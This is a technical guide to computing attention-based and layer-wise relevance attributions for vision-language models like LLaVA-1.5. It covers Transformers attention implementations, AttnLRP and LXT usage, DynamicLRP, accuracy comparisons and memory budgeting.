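### What the Transformers library returns

Users of the library choose the implementation with the argument `attn_implementation` and request attention maps with `output_attentions=True`. SDPA is the default for any part of a multimodal model that the user's setting leaves out. A fused kernel cannot return attention maps, and how the library handles a request for them has varied between versions and models.

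Some versions fell back to eager attention and logged a message. In January 2025, gante (2025), a contributor to the library, proposed making this fallback silent when PyTorch compiles the model. Other code rejected requests for attention maps. In *[Whisper] Help me understand output_attentions & Whisper's attention mechanism options*, a user of the speech recognition model Whisper asked why its SDPA and FlashAttention classes were incompatible with `output_attentions`. The user needed a timestamp for each word, and the library's timestamp code requests the attention maps. Eager attention computes these maps anyway, so the option only has to collect them, as the user had assumed, but a fused kernel does not produce complete maps.

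According to Hugging Face's *Transformers v5*, version 5 of the library keeps the eager code in each model's own file and moves the other implementations to a shared interface. Under this interface, an attention function returns its output and, optionally, the attention weights, so a function built on a fused kernel can omit the weights. The interface's documentation for version 5.12 doesn't specify whether requesting the weights under SDPA or FlashAttention then produces empty entries, a fallback or an error.

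It is safest to set eager attention explicitly and test it on a short input. The output should contain one array of maps per layer, and every row should sum to one. If the maps are still missing, the cause may be a bug. SemanticDiff's *Fix CLIPOutput attentions not being returned* describes one that version 5 introduced in CLIP, the type of vision encoder LLaVA-1.5 uses. The last step of CLIP's code no longer passed on the hidden states and attention maps, so users who requested the maps received `None`. The release notes for version 5.1.0, *New Model additions*, list the fix.

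### Failures and their symptoms

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The attention output is empty | A fused kernel is active, or the library has a bug | Set eager attention and check the version |
| The maps exist but have no gradients | PyTorch discarded the gradients, or the logit doesn't depend on these maps | Keep the gradients, and take the maps from the main computation |
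| Memory runs out on long inputs only | The library or PyTorch switched to a plain implementation | Force a fused kernel, or budget for eager attention |
| The logit differs slightly from the original run | The two implementations round differently | Compare the logits under both |
| The logit differs a lot | The causal mask is missing | Check that the entries above the diagonal are zero |

During a backward pass, PyTorch discards the gradients of intermediate results as soon as it has used them. Calling `retain_grad()` on every attention map before the backward pass keeps the maps' gradients. This doesn't work if the code takes the layer's output from a fused kernel and computes the maps separately from Q and K. Those maps have the correct values, but the logit isn't computed from them, so PyTorch has no gradient to assign. The gradient can still be computed as GVᵀ, where G is the gradient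 of the logit with respect to the attention head's output.

A fallback to eager attention can go unnoticed in a short test. With a 32-bit softmax, it adds 2.5 GB to a LLaVA-1.5-7B run at 640 positions, but at 4,096 positions it raises the peak from 29 GB to 131 GB. SDPA can cause the same problem even if the attention maps aren't requested. If none of its fused kernels supports the input, it uses a plain implementation that stores the maps for the backward pass without returning them. PyTorch's `sdpa_kernel` setting can restrict SDPA to FlashAttention, so that an unsupported input causes an error instead.

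Eager and fused attention can give slightly different outputs because they perform the same sums in a different order and the fused kernel also multiplies by rescaling factors, as *Is Flash Attention Stable?* (2024) describes. After one code change published on SemanticDiff, SDPA exactly reproduced the earlier outputs of ESMFold2, a protein model, while eager attention differed by up to 0.0013. The developers attribute this difference to the softmax's 16-bit precision. They used random weights on a CPU, so the difference in a trained vision-language model could be larger or smaller.

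Small numerical differences between attention implementations matter mainly when two candidate words have almost the same logit. The model may have answered "red" with a fused kernel but give "orange" a higher logit when the researcher reruns it with eager attention. The researcher can still attribute the logit of "red", but should report that the two runs gave different answers.

### Eager attention in part of the model

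The Transformers library lets a researcher choose the attention implementation separately for a multimodal model's vision encoder and language decoder. LLaVA-1.5's encoder maps are small, so a researcher can run the encoder with eager attention and the decoder with a fused kernel. The backward pass still runs through the fused decoder, so it can compute the gradients of the answer token's logit with respect to the encoder's attention maps. For Gemma 3, it makes more sense to use a fused kernel in the encoder and eager attention in the decoder, since the encoder's maps are much larger than the decoder's for a single image.

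The setting doesn't distinguish between layers, so a researcher who wants different implementations in different layers has to register a custom attention function. The library passes each layer's module to this function, which can then identify the layer and either run eager code or call a fused kernel.

This suits the rule of Sengupta and colleagues, which multiplies only the maps of the last K layers. Suppose K is 4 and the input to LLaVA-1.5-7B has 4,096 positions. The gradient of a layer's map depends only on that layer and the layers above it, so the first 28 layers can run without gradient recording. Peak memory is then about 29 GB: 14.1 GB for the weights, 12.9 GB for the two copies of the last four layers' maps, and 1.8 GB for other activations. However, the heatmap leaves out all mixing between positions in the first 28 layers. By layer 29, the hidden state at an image position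 may contain information from other parts of the image, but the rule still credits all of it to that position.

A custom attention function can also run without the causal mask. Hugging Face warns that the library passes no mask if the user registers an attention function without a matching mask function. SemanticDiff's *Warn about forgetting attention mask functions* recounts that the contributor who added this warning had changed a minor detail of a model's attention and found that the model began attending to later tokens. In an attribution run that stops just before "red", the last position has no later tokens to attend to, but the image tokens would attend to the question after them, so their hidden states and the heatmap would be wrong.

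Eager code adds the mask to the scores, so a mask of ones and zeros would run without an error but exclude nothing.

Eager attention is also slower, and the published timings depend heavily on the task. Usman, Ayub and colleagues (2026), in *VisConf*, tested it during text generation. Their method samples several answers to a question and chooses among them partly by the share of attention that falls on the image, so it needs attention weights for every generated token. On Qwen2.5-VL-3B, they replayed stored answers to 120 questions from the MMMU-Pro benchmark, using the same tokens under both implementations. These are the median ratios:

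| Candidate answers per question | Time with eager attention, relative to FlashAttention-2 |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.99 |
| 16 | 1.01 |
| 32 | 1.18 |

The gap is probably small because the replay used the key-value cache. With the cache, the model computes square attention maps only once, when it reads the image and the question, and each new token then adds one row to each map. The test also included no backward pass. An attribution run computes the square maps for the whole sequence and then backpropagates through them, so these ratios probably underestimate the slowdown.

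Training speeds are a closer guide, since training includes a backward pass. Dao trained a text-only model with 1.3 billion parameters on eight A100s. FlashAttention-2 made training 1.4 times as fast as a baseline without FlashAttention at a context of about 2,000 tokens, and 3.1 times as fast at about 8,000.

### Recomputing one row

Some methods need only the row of each attention map for the position that predicts the answer token. The researcher can compute this row while the model runs with a fused kernel. In each head, the row is softmax(qKᵀ/√d), where q is that position's query, K contains all the keys, and d is the head dimension. The query and keys must already include the model's position encoding. In models whose query heads share keys and values, each query head must use the keys assigned to it.

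At 4,096 positions, the rows for all 1,024 heads of LLaVA-1.5-7B take

32 layers × 32 heads × 4,096 entries × 2 bytes = 8.4 MB,

compared with 34 GB for the full maps. The same row of the attention gradient is the position's row of G multiplied by Vᵀ, and takes another 8.4 MB. PyTorch provides G if the researcher keeps the gradient of the attention output.

These rows are enough to display raw attention, or to average A ⊙ ∇A over layers without multiplying the layers together. They aren't enough for attention rollout or the gradient-weighted rule, which also follow indirect paths. In the earlier toy example, half of the sky's score of 0.2 came through the bus token, a path that uses the bus token's row in layer 1. With only the text token's rows, the sky's score falls to 0.1 and the bus's from 1.18 to 0.98. In a real decoder, the missing paths include every case where information passes from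 one image token to another before reaching the answer position.

### Accumulating relevance from the top layer down

The gradient-weighted rule can include all these paths without storing every layer's maps. The heatmap uses only one row of the final matrix

R = (I + Ā_L)…(I + Ā_1),

where Ā is a layer's gradient-weighted map. Let e be a row vector with a 1 at the answer position and zeros elsewhere. The required row is eR. Matrix multiplication can proceed from either end, so the row can start at the last layer:

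r ← e, and then r ← r + rĀ for each layer from L down to 1.

At every step, r is a single row with one number per position. In the toy example it starts as (0, 0, 1). Layer 2 adds the text token's row, (0.1, 0.5, 0.2), which gives (0.1, 0.5, 1.2). In layer 1, the sky's row of Ā is zero, the bus's row is (0.2, 0.4, 0) and the text token's row is (0, 0.4, 0.1), so

rĀ = 0.5 × (0.2, 0.4, 0) + 1.2 × (0, 0.4, 0.1) = (0.1, 0.68, 0.12).

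Adding this to r gives (0.2, 1.18, 1.32), the same scores as before.

The usual calculation starts at layer 1, whose attention gradient is the last one that the backward pass produces. All the other layers' maps and gradients have to wait in memory until then. The calculation from the top uses the layers in the same order as the backward pass. When the pass reaches a layer, Q, K and V are still in memory and G has just become available. The code can then do the following:

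1. Rebuild A from Q and K.
2. Compute ∇A = GVᵀ.
3. Update r.
4. Discard both matrices before the pass moves to the next layer.

One layer's attention maps take 1.1 GB at 4,096 positions in 16-bit numbers, and their gradients take the same. The code can use less memory by processing one head at a time, since the rule sets negative products to zero before it averages the heads. A single head's map takes 34 MB. With a fused kernel for the model itself, the whole run then stays close to 29 GB, compared with 131 GB for eager attention and a 32-bit softmax. Rebuilding A and ∇A adds about 8.8 trillion operations, or 6%, to the 137 trillion estimated for one attribution at this length.

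The result is exact up to rounding. The method of Sengupta and colleagues, which rescales each row to sum to one, can also run in this order, because a row's sum depends only on its own layer. But each run covers only one answer token, because each token has different attention gradients and needs its own backward pass.

A modified kernel could avoid storing even one head's map. FlashAttention's backward pass already has matching blocks of A and ∇A on the chip. The modified kernel would multiply them entry by entry, set negative products to zero, weight each row by its entry in r and sum the columns. The existing kernel already sums contributions to the gradients of K and V this way, one block of keys at a time. The modified kernel would return one number per position in addition to the usual gradients.

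### Computing statistics inside the kernel

*HAP* (Sun, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar addition to FlashAttention's forward pass. HAP speeds up vision-language models by removing image tokens that matter little for the question. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, it kept 32 of the 576 image tokens and preserved 99.1% of the model's performance, averaged over nine benchmarks.

To choose the tokens, HAP gives more weight to heads whose attention over the image depends on the text. It measures this dependence as

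I(V; T) / H(V),

where H(V) is the entropy of the head's attention over the image tokens and I(V; T) is the part of it that the text tokens explain. The score is zero if every text token attends to the image in the same way.

Sun and colleagues propose computing the necessary statistics while each block of scores is on the chip. The kernel would update a few running quantities, such as a maximum or a sum, and write them to main memory once per layer. They report that this adds less than 2% to FlashAttention's running time and uses a few kilobytes of memory in a 32-layer model. Both figures apply only to the forward pass, because HAP uses no gradients.

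Sun and colleagues' description of the kernel is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the method. HAP ranks image tokens by the average attention each one receives from the text, and a few numbers per layer can't hold a separate average for every image token. Elsewhere, they write that HAP reuses the attention matrices from the forward pass, which a fused kernel doesn't store.

One average per head and image token would be enough for the final ranking once the head weights are known. These averages would take 1.2 MB in LLaVA-1.5-7B. However, the kernel would need a second pass over the scores to compute them, because they use normalised attention weights and a row's normaliser isn't final until the kernel has processed the row's last block. The top-down calculation for gradient-weighted attention doesn't have this problem, because the forward pass saves L for every row before the backward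 pass begins.

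## Running relevance propagation in a single backward pass

In a transformer, relevance propagation can divide the answer token's logit among the inputs in one ordinary backward pass, once the researcher has changed a few derivatives. Unlike gradient-weighted attention, it doesn't need the attention maps.

### The conservation rule and AttnLRP

At the output, the relevance equals the answer token's logit. Each unit j in the network then divides its relevance R_j among the units that feed into it, and a unit that feeds several others adds up its shares. The total should stay the same from layer to layer:

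Σᵢ Rᵢ (layer l − 1) = Σⱼ Rⱼ (layer l) = logit.

Because of this conservation rule, each score can be read as a part of the logit. If the logit is 12 and the relevances of the image tokens sum to 5, the image accounts for five twelfths of the logit.

Relevance can be divided in many ways that satisfy the conservation rule, so each type of operation needs a more specific rule. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) derives rules for transformers by approximating each operation with a linear function.

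In a linear layer, each input receives relevance in proportion to its contribution. Suppose z = 3x₁ − x₂, with x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1. The contributions are 6 and −1, and z is 5. If z has a relevance of 10, x₁ receives 12 and x₂ receives −2. In general,

Rᵢ = Σⱼ xᵢwᵢⱼ Rⱼ / (zⱼ + ε),

where the small number ε prevents division by zero. If the layer has a bias, the bias absorbs a share that goes no further.

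An element-wise function such as SiLU, the non-linear function in LLaVA's decoder, has one input, which receives all the relevance.

Normalisation divides a hidden state by a measure of its size. Multiplying the hidden state by 1.01 barely changes the result, so a linear approximation around the input attributes almost nothing to that input. Achtibat and colleagues put the loss of relevance at 99% for typical values. AttnLRP instead treats the divisor as a constant and passes the relevance through unchanged.

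AttnLRP gives each of two multiplied activations half of their product's relevance. This equal split matches their Shapley values, which average what each factor adds over the two orders of switching them on from zero. The factor switched on first adds nothing because the other is still zero, and the second adds the whole product. Each entry of a matrix product such as AV is a sum of such products, so AttnLRP first divides the entry's relevance among the terms and then splits each term's share equally between its two factors.

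For the softmax, AttnLRP uses a linear approximation around the actual scores S. If R_A is the relevance of the attention weights A in one row, the score at position i receives

Sᵢ × (R_A,ᵢ − Aᵢ Σₖ R_A,ₖ).

The four-position row in the FlashAttention example had scores of 0, 0.69, 1.10 and 1.39, attention weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and an output of 7. With a gradient of 0.2, the output has a relevance of 7 × 0.2 = 1.4.

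| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Attention weights | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Scores, after the softmax rule | 0 | 0.18 | −0.23 | −0.11 | −0.16 |

The values still receive a relevance of 0.7, but propagating the other 0.7 back through the softmax turns it into −0.16. The missing 0.86 goes to a bias, so AttnLRP doesn't conserve relevance among the inputs here. Achtibat and colleagues defend this by arguing that a softmax over N positions outputs 1/N at each position even when every score is zero, so part of its output doesn't come from its inputs.

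### The rules as modified derivatives

Arras and colleagues derive the equivalence between relevance propagation and input×gradient one operation at a time. Let dz be the modified derivative of the logit with respect to an activation z, and define the relevance of z as z × dz. At the output, dz is 1, so the relevance is the logit. In a linear layer, the chain rule gives dxᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼdzⱼ. Multiplying by xᵢ and replacing dzⱼ with Rⱼ/zⱼ gives the linear rule above with ε = 0. The code never divides by zⱼ, so it doesn't need an ε.

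| Operation | Change to the derivative |
|---|---|
| Linear layer | None |
| Element-wise function g(z) | g(z)/z replaces g′(z) |
| Normalisation | The divisor counts as a constant |
| Product of two activations | Half of the usual derivative for each factor |
| Softmax | None |

In the SiLU function, for example, an input of 2 has an ordinary derivative of 1.09 and a modified derivative of 0.88.

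PyTorch can make these changes with its `detach()` function, which returns an array with the same values that the backward pass treats as a constant. To halve the derivatives of a product ab, the code computes ½ab + detach(½ab). The value is still ab, so the model's output doesn't change, but the derivative with respect to a is ½b instead of b. The backward pass runs as usual.

The normalisation rule helps explain why plain input×gradient works poorly. Decoders such as LLaVA's normalise the last hidden state before computing the logits. Because a logit hardly changes when that hidden state is scaled up or down, the products of the state's entries and their ordinary derivatives sum to almost zero, whatever the logit is. Treating the normalisation's divisor as a constant makes the sum equal the logit.

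The same formula works outside language models. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) applies it to a forecasting model and averages the absolute relevance over many samples to estimate how much each input variable matters.

### Attention without the attention map

A fused kernel computes the scores, softmax and output in one step, so a researcher can't insert detached copies between them. The two halvings can take place outside the kernel, however. Given the gradient G of the attention output, the ordinary backward pass computes

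∇V = AᵀG,
∇S = A ⊙ (GVᵀ − D),
∇Q = ∇S K/√d,
∇K = (∇S)ᵀQ/√d,

where D holds the row sums of A ⊙ GVᵀ.

AttnLRP halves the derivatives at the product AV, which halves ∇V and the attention gradient GVᵀ. The softmax keeps its ordinary derivative, so D and ∇S are also halved. AttnLRP halves the derivatives again at the product QKᵀ, which leaves the gradients of the queries and keys at ¼ of their ordinary values.

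These factors don't depend on anything inside the kernel, so the code can replace V with ½V + ½detach(V), Q with ¼Q + ¾detach(Q), and K in the same way before calling it. The kernel receives the same numbers and computes its ordinary gradients, and the backward pass then multiplies the gradient for V by ½ and those for Q and K by ¼. The extra work grows only linearly with sequence length. The estimate of 29 GB for LLaVA-1.5-7B at 4,096 positions therefore changes little, apart from temporary copies of individual arrays.

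CP-LRP, an older variant that Ali and colleagues proposed in 2022, is even simpler. It treats the attention weights as constants and assigns all the relevance at AV to the values. In code, the researcher detaches Q and K before the kernel. No relevance passes through the softmax or reaches its bias. But a question word that affects the answer only by directing attention to part of the image receives no relevance.

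The documentation for LXT (LRP eXplains Transformers), the library Achtibat and colleagues released for AttnLRP, doesn't specify which attention implementations it supports. In the *Quickstart*, the LLaMA example uses the Transformers library's default, normally SDPA, while the GPT-2 example explicitly sets eager attention. The LLaMA example therefore probably runs with a fused kernel, but LXT with SDPA is worth testing on the installed versions.

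A short test can show whether the patch works with the chosen kernel. The researcher passes random queries, keys and values through the model's attention function before and after patching, with the same gradient at the output. If the patch works, the gradient of the values halves and the gradients of the queries and keys fall to a quarter of their original size. If the gradients don't change, the patch doesn't affect this implementation, and the heatmap will be wrong even though the run finishes normally. Measuring peak memory at several sequence lengths shows whether the model is storing attention maps.

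### A run with LXT

The LLaMA example in the *Quickstart* attributes one predicted token to the words of a passage about Mount Everest. The prompt asks how high climbers got in 1922 and ends partway through the number, so the model has to supply the next digits. The run has six steps:

1. `monkey_patch` replaces parts of the LLaMA code with versions that have the modified derivatives. This comes before loading the model.
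2. The code loads the model in 16-bit numbers and freezes its parameters.
3. It looks up the input tokens' vectors and turns on gradients for them, because PyTorch can't differentiate with respect to whole-number token IDs.
4. It runs a forward pass with the key-value cache off and selects the highest logit at the last position.
5. It calls `backward()` on that logit.
6. It multiplies each input vector by its gradient entry by entry and sums the products, which gives one relevance score per token.

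The last step converts the products to 32-bit numbers before summing them. LXT also works with models with 4-bit weights, but the relevances still need 16-bit numbers. Multiplying a hidden layer's activations by their gradients from the same backward pass gives the relevance at that layer.

The example divides all scores by the largest absolute score for display. This discards the scale that the conservation rule provides, so researchers who want to compare the image's share across answers should save the raw scores first.

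Negative scores mark tokens that lowered the logit. In one example, a BERT classifier wrongly classifies a sentence containing "they has" as grammatically acceptable. The word "has" receives negative relevance, so it lowered the logit for that answer.

The signs in the heatmap can be misleading if the logit is negative, as it usually is in GPT-2. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the model's predictions, but it can reverse these signs. LXT's developers recommend a contrastive explanation for GPT-2, which starts the backward pass with 1 at the chosen token and −1/N at each of the others, where N is the vocabulary size. They say this works well but haven't benchmarked it.

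### What the efficient version saves

LXT has two versions. The efficient one uses the modified derivatives described above. The explicit one, which Achtibat and colleagues used in their original experiments, replaces PyTorch's backward function for each operation with code that computes relevance directly. This version is useful for studying the rules or trying new ones.

Arras and colleagues timed AttnLRP using their own implementation of the modified derivatives and using explicit LXT. Their implementation was 1.83–1.98 times as fast on BERT-base and 1.54–1.61 times as fast on Llama-3.2-1B, based on medians over 1,000 sentences on V100 and A100 GPUs. The Llama inputs averaged only 11 tokens, so the ratio could be quite different for a sequence with thousands of image tokens.

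The LXT page *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation eXplains Transformers* states, without a derivation, that computation scales as O(1) and memory as O(√N) with the number of layers N. A backward pass takes longer with more layers, so O(1) can only refer to the number of passes. One pass gives relevances for every layer, whereas a perturbation method has to run separately for each hidden layer.

The O(√N) memory figure holds only with gradient checkpointing, which can store activations at about √N points and recompute the others √N layers at a time. Without checkpointing, stored activations grow in proportion to N. The figure applies only to activations, because the weights grow in proportion to N either way.

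### Supported models and vision-language models

LXT's *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Transformers*, the page for version 2.1, lists these models:

| Model family | Status |
|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 and 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 2, BERT | Supported |
| GPT-2 | Supported, best with contrastive explanations |
| Qwen 3 | Experimental, with attribution skewed toward the first token |
| Vision transformers | Supported |

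The developers tested this version with Transformers 4.52.4 and PyTorch 2.6.0. Transformers 5 reorganised the attention code, so the test of the attention factors matters most for anyone using a newer release. LRP is patented, and LXT's licence note allows free use only for personal and scientific purposes.

The warning about Qwen 3 matters for Qwen3-VL, whose decoder comes from the same family. If the first token has most of the relevance, dividing every score by the largest makes the image tokens look almost blank in the heatmap. Leaving that token out before scaling would make them visible, but their scores could still be wrong.

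The list doesn't include a complete vision-language model such as LLaVA. LLaVA-1.5's decoder belongs to the LLaMA family, so a researcher can apply the LLaMA patch to it and build the input by hand:

1. Run the vision encoder and projector without gradient recording.
2. Insert the resulting image tokens among the text tokens' vectors, at the positions of the image placeholders.
3. Turn on gradients for the combined sequence and pass it to the patched decoder.
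4. Call `backward()` on the answer token's logit.
5. Multiply and sum as before, then arrange the 576 image scores in their 24×24 grid.

The decoder must also receive the same position numbers and attention mask as in the full model. Some models number image tokens by row and column or let them attend to one another in both directions, and the software may derive these settings from token IDs that are no longer available. Comparing the logit with the one from the original run will usually reveal a mismatch. If a model has its own copy of the decoder code, patching the text-only version has no effect.

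For Qwen3-VL, the forward pass must also include the encoder features that enter the first three decoder layers. To attribute relevance to these features, the researcher must also enable their gradients and multiply the features by them.

Attribution to individual pixels requires modified derivatives in the vision encoder too. Achtibat and colleagues found that gradients in vision transformers produce noisy heatmaps, while language models show no visible noise. They reduce the noise with the gamma rule, which increases the weight of positive contributions in linear layers:

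Rᵢ = Σⱼ xᵢ(wᵢⱼ + γwᵢⱼ⁺) Rⱼ / Σₖ xₖ(wₖⱼ + γwₖⱼ⁺),

where w⁺ is w if it is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose two positive inputs contribute 3 and −2 to an output of 1, and the output's relevance is also 1. The ordinary linear rule gives them 3 and −2. With γ = 1, the first contribution doubles to 6 and the sum becomes 4, so the relevances are 1.5 and −0.5. Large positive and negative scores that nearly cancel are a common form of noise, and the gamma rule shrinks them.

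LXT uses the Zennit library for the gamma rule. Its vision transformer example tries every combination of three γ values for the convolution and five for the linear layers, which takes 15 forward and backward passes. The user then picks a setting by looking at the heatmaps. This favours heatmaps that look right to a person, even if the model relied on something else in the image. Choosing γ by masking the highest-scoring regions on a separate set of images would avoid that bias.

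Stopping the propagation at the image tokens avoids the noise and the search for γ. The heatmap is coarser, but a 24×24 grid is probably good enough for most questions about which object the model used.

### DynamicLRP: rules for operations instead of models

LXT needs a new patch whenever a model's code changes. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) introduces DynamicLRP, which avoids this by working on PyTorch's computation graph. The graph records every basic operation in the forward pass, such as an addition or a matrix product, and DynamicLRP has rules for 47 types of operation. A new model that uses only those 47 needs no patch.

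The graph stores values needed for gradients, so some of the values needed for relevance are missing. For example, an addition c = a + b has a derivative of 1 for both inputs, so PyTorch doesn't store a and b, but DynamicLRP needs their values to divide the relevance between them. It postpones the calculation by creating what Lee and Millan Arias call a promise, and continues backward through the graph until it reaches an operation that did store its values. It uses these to recompute a and b, divides the relevance, and applies the postponed steps.

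Lee and Millan Arias checked the computation graphs of 15 models, including Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen3-0.6B, the vision encoder SigLIP 2 and the chart-reading model DePlot. DynamicLRP had rules for 31,440 of the 31,465 operations. This shows that DynamicLRP can process these graphs, but not that its attributions are accurate.

They tested accuracy on a smaller set of models. For the vision transformer ViT-B/16, they blurred the most relevant patches of an image first, then repeated the test starting with the least relevant. A good attribution makes the model's score fall quickly in the first test and slowly in the second. The area between the two curves measures the difference:

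| ViT-B/16, 1,000 images | Area between curves | Iterations per second | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| DynamicLRP | 1.46 | 9.74 | 1.6 GB |
| AttnLRP | 1.46 | 6.02 | 0.96 GB |
| Input×gradient | −0.003 | 59.89 | 2.1 GB |
| Integrated gradients | 0.10 | Not measurable | Over 12 GB |
| Random scores | −0.02 | – | – |

DynamicLRP matched AttnLRP's accuracy and ran 1.6 times as fast, but used two thirds more memory. On VGG16, an older convolutional network, it was slightly more accurate than Zennit's relevance propagation (1.77 against 1.69), but it was 26% slower and used 2.3 GB of memory instead of 1.4 GB.

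Both relevance methods were much slower than input×gradient on ViT-B/16, although all three use one backward pass. DynamicLRP used the gamma rule in this test, and the AttnLRP run probably did too, since that rule is recommended for vision transformers. The gamma rule needs extra matrix products in every linear layer. AttnLRP doesn't use it in a language decoder, so the slowdown should be much smaller there. Input×gradient's higher memory use is odd, since it needs no more stored activations than AttnLRP. The runs may have differed in batch size or in whether the weights were frozen.

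DynamicLRP's memory use could be a problem on larger models. Lee and Millan Arias show that the overhead is at most proportional to the number of promises times the size of the largest stored array. The language model RoBERTa-large has 24 layers and creates 243 promises, or about ten per layer. At the same rate, LLaVA-1.5-7B's decoder would create about 320. With a fused kernel, the decoder's largest stored arrays take 90 MB each at 4,096 positions, so one per promise would add 29 GB. The actual overhead should be lower because many of the arrays are smaller. Lee and Millan Arias aim their method at models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters.

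DynamicLRP also has a rule for PyTorch's SDPA function, but Lee and Millan Arias don't measure the rule's memory use with long inputs. If it rebuilds the full attention map, it would temporarily need at least 1.1 GB for each layer of LLaVA's decoder at 4,096 positions.

### Different scores for the same function

Two networks that compute the same function should have the same attributions, a property called implementation invariance. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) proves that AttnLRP's product rule doesn't guarantee it. The paper's example is y = x₁x₂x₃ with inputs 2, 3 and 4, so y is 24.

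| Order of multiplication | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (x₁x₂)x₃ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| x₁(x₂x₃) | 12 | 6 | 6 |

Each multiplication halves the relevance, so the factor multiplied last gets the most. But setting any one input to zero lowers y by 24, regardless of the order in which the code multiplies them.

You et al. then trained a small attention model without softmax on images of handwritten digits. Without the softmax, (QKᵀ)V and Q(KᵀV) are equal, so they could run the same weights in both orders. AttnLRP's scores for the two versions had a correlation of 0.79, while integrated gradients gave identical scores for both.

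This is a flaw in the product rule, but it probably has little practical effect on current decoders. In ordinary attention, the softmax sits between the two products, so the code can't reorder them. Switching from eager attention to a fused kernel doesn't change the scores, except for rounding, if the factors of ½ and ¼ stay outside the kernel. Reordering the model's other products could change the scores. You and colleagues suggest treating larger blocks of attention as single operations. This works for the product of three inputs because Achtibat and colleagues' rule for N factors gives each input 8.

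*Revisiting LRP* (2025) raises a separate objection, calling positional attribution the "missing ingredient" in explaining transformers. GPT-2 and BERT add a position vector to each word's vector before the first layer. LXT's examples multiply the gradient by the word vector only, so the heatmap leaves out the position vector's share of the relevance.

LLaMA-type decoders encode position by rotating the queries and keys. Multiplying each entry of a query by its gradient and adding the products gives the same total before and after the rotation, so all the relevance passes to the token's content and none to its position. If a head always attends to the previous token, whatever it is, that token's content receives relevance that is due to its position. In LLaVA-1.5, the image tokens already contain the position vectors that the vision encoder added, so the heatmap includes the relevance of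 those vectors but can't separate what a patch shows from where it is.

### Agreement with leave-one-out

Leave-one-out removes one token at a time and measures how much the logit falls. You et al. used it as their reference for two BERT-base classifiers that judge whether a review is positive, one trained on short passages (SST) and the other on full film reviews (IMDB). They also removed tokens cumulatively in order of relevance, and compared the results of starting with the most relevant token and starting with the least relevant. A larger gap between the two results means a better ranking.

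| | SST: correlation with leave-one-out | SST: gap | IMDB: correlation with leave-one-out | IMDB: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |

You et al. attribute much of AttnLRP's error to the softmax rule. When they kept the rule in layers 1–6 of the SST model and treated attention weights as constants from layer 7 on, the correlation rose to 0.55, slightly above CP-LRP's. They suggest that the linear approximation fails when several scores are large and similar. The attention weights then look flat, and small changes to the scores are a poor guide to the effect of removing a token.

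But an attribution can be good even if its correlation with leave-one-out is low. If two image tokens both show the red side of the bus, removing either one may leave the answer unchanged, so leave-one-out gives both a score near zero. AttnLRP can give relevance to both. The IMDB results fit this explanation, since ranking by leave-one-out produced less than half the gap of either relevance method. Redundancy is likely even more common in images, where neighbouring patches often look alike. You et al. also acknowledge that removing tokens can create inputs unlike those the model saw in training.

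### Which variant is more accurate?

Arras and colleagues tested attributions on subject-verb agreement, where the correct answer is known. In "the keys to the cabinet are", the verb's form depends on "keys", so a good attribution should highlight that word. Their dataset has about 29,000 sentences from Wikipedia, each with at least one misleading noun between the subject and the verb. They attributed the difference between the logits of the correct and incorrect verb forms, using only sentences that the model got right. The table gives the share of sentences in which the subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens.

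| | BERT-base | GPT-2 XL | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| CP-LRP | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| ALTI-Logit | – | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| Size of the gradient | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| Input×gradient | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| Random scores | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.24 |

ALTI-Logit traces the logit back through attention using two forward passes and no backward pass, but it needs the attention maps.

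AttnLRP was the most accurate method on Llama, but ALTI-Logit and CP-LRP did better on GPT-2. Arras and colleagues can't explain the difference, since the models have mostly similar components. Their BERT results also differ from those of You and colleagues, whose reference favoured CP-LRP. The two studies used different tasks and definitions of a correct attribution, so neither shows that one variant is better in general.

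For a LLaVA-type decoder, AttnLRP is the better starting point because the Llama results are the closest match. Achtibat and colleagues also argue that CP-LRP leaves out part of the computation, since it assigns no relevance to queries and keys. When a model answers a visual question, that part includes how it finds the relevant object. Running CP-LRP as well takes only one more forward and backward pass. If the two heatmaps disagree about the main region, the researcher should treat both with caution.

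All these accuracy tests used text-only models or image classifiers. The modified derivatives did matter, since plain input×gradient was close to random on GPT-2 XL and ViT-B/16 and only moderately better on Llama. More computation didn't guarantee better scores, as integrated gradients did worse than both relevance methods on BERT and worse than AttnLRP on ViT-B/16.

The relevance pass loses accuracy mainly when predicting the effect of removing a single token. A researcher who needs to know that effect can measure it directly for the few regions that matter. In LLaVA-1.5 at 640 positions, one relevance pass takes about 18 trillion operations, and masking the highest-scoring image tokens in ten steps takes another 88 trillion. Together they take about 2% of the computation needed to mask all 576 image tokens one by one.

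## Making the backward pass fit in memory

With a fused kernel, one attribution run on LLaVA-1.5-7B needs about 29 GB at 4,096 positions, which is too much for a 24 GB card. The table lists methods for reducing memory use, in the order to try them. The figures are estimates from the memory and operation formulas, and each row applies one method to the 29 GB run.

| Measure | Peak memory | Time | Same computation? |
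|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze the parameters | 34 to 29 GB, or 48 to 29 GB in repeated runs | Shorter | Yes |
| Switch off the key-value cache | Up to 2 GB less | No change | Yes |
| Gradient checkpointing | 29 to 16 GB | Almost half as long again | Yes |
| Stop halfway down the decoder | 29 to 22 GB | About a quarter shorter | Yes, but the heatmap covers only the upper layers |
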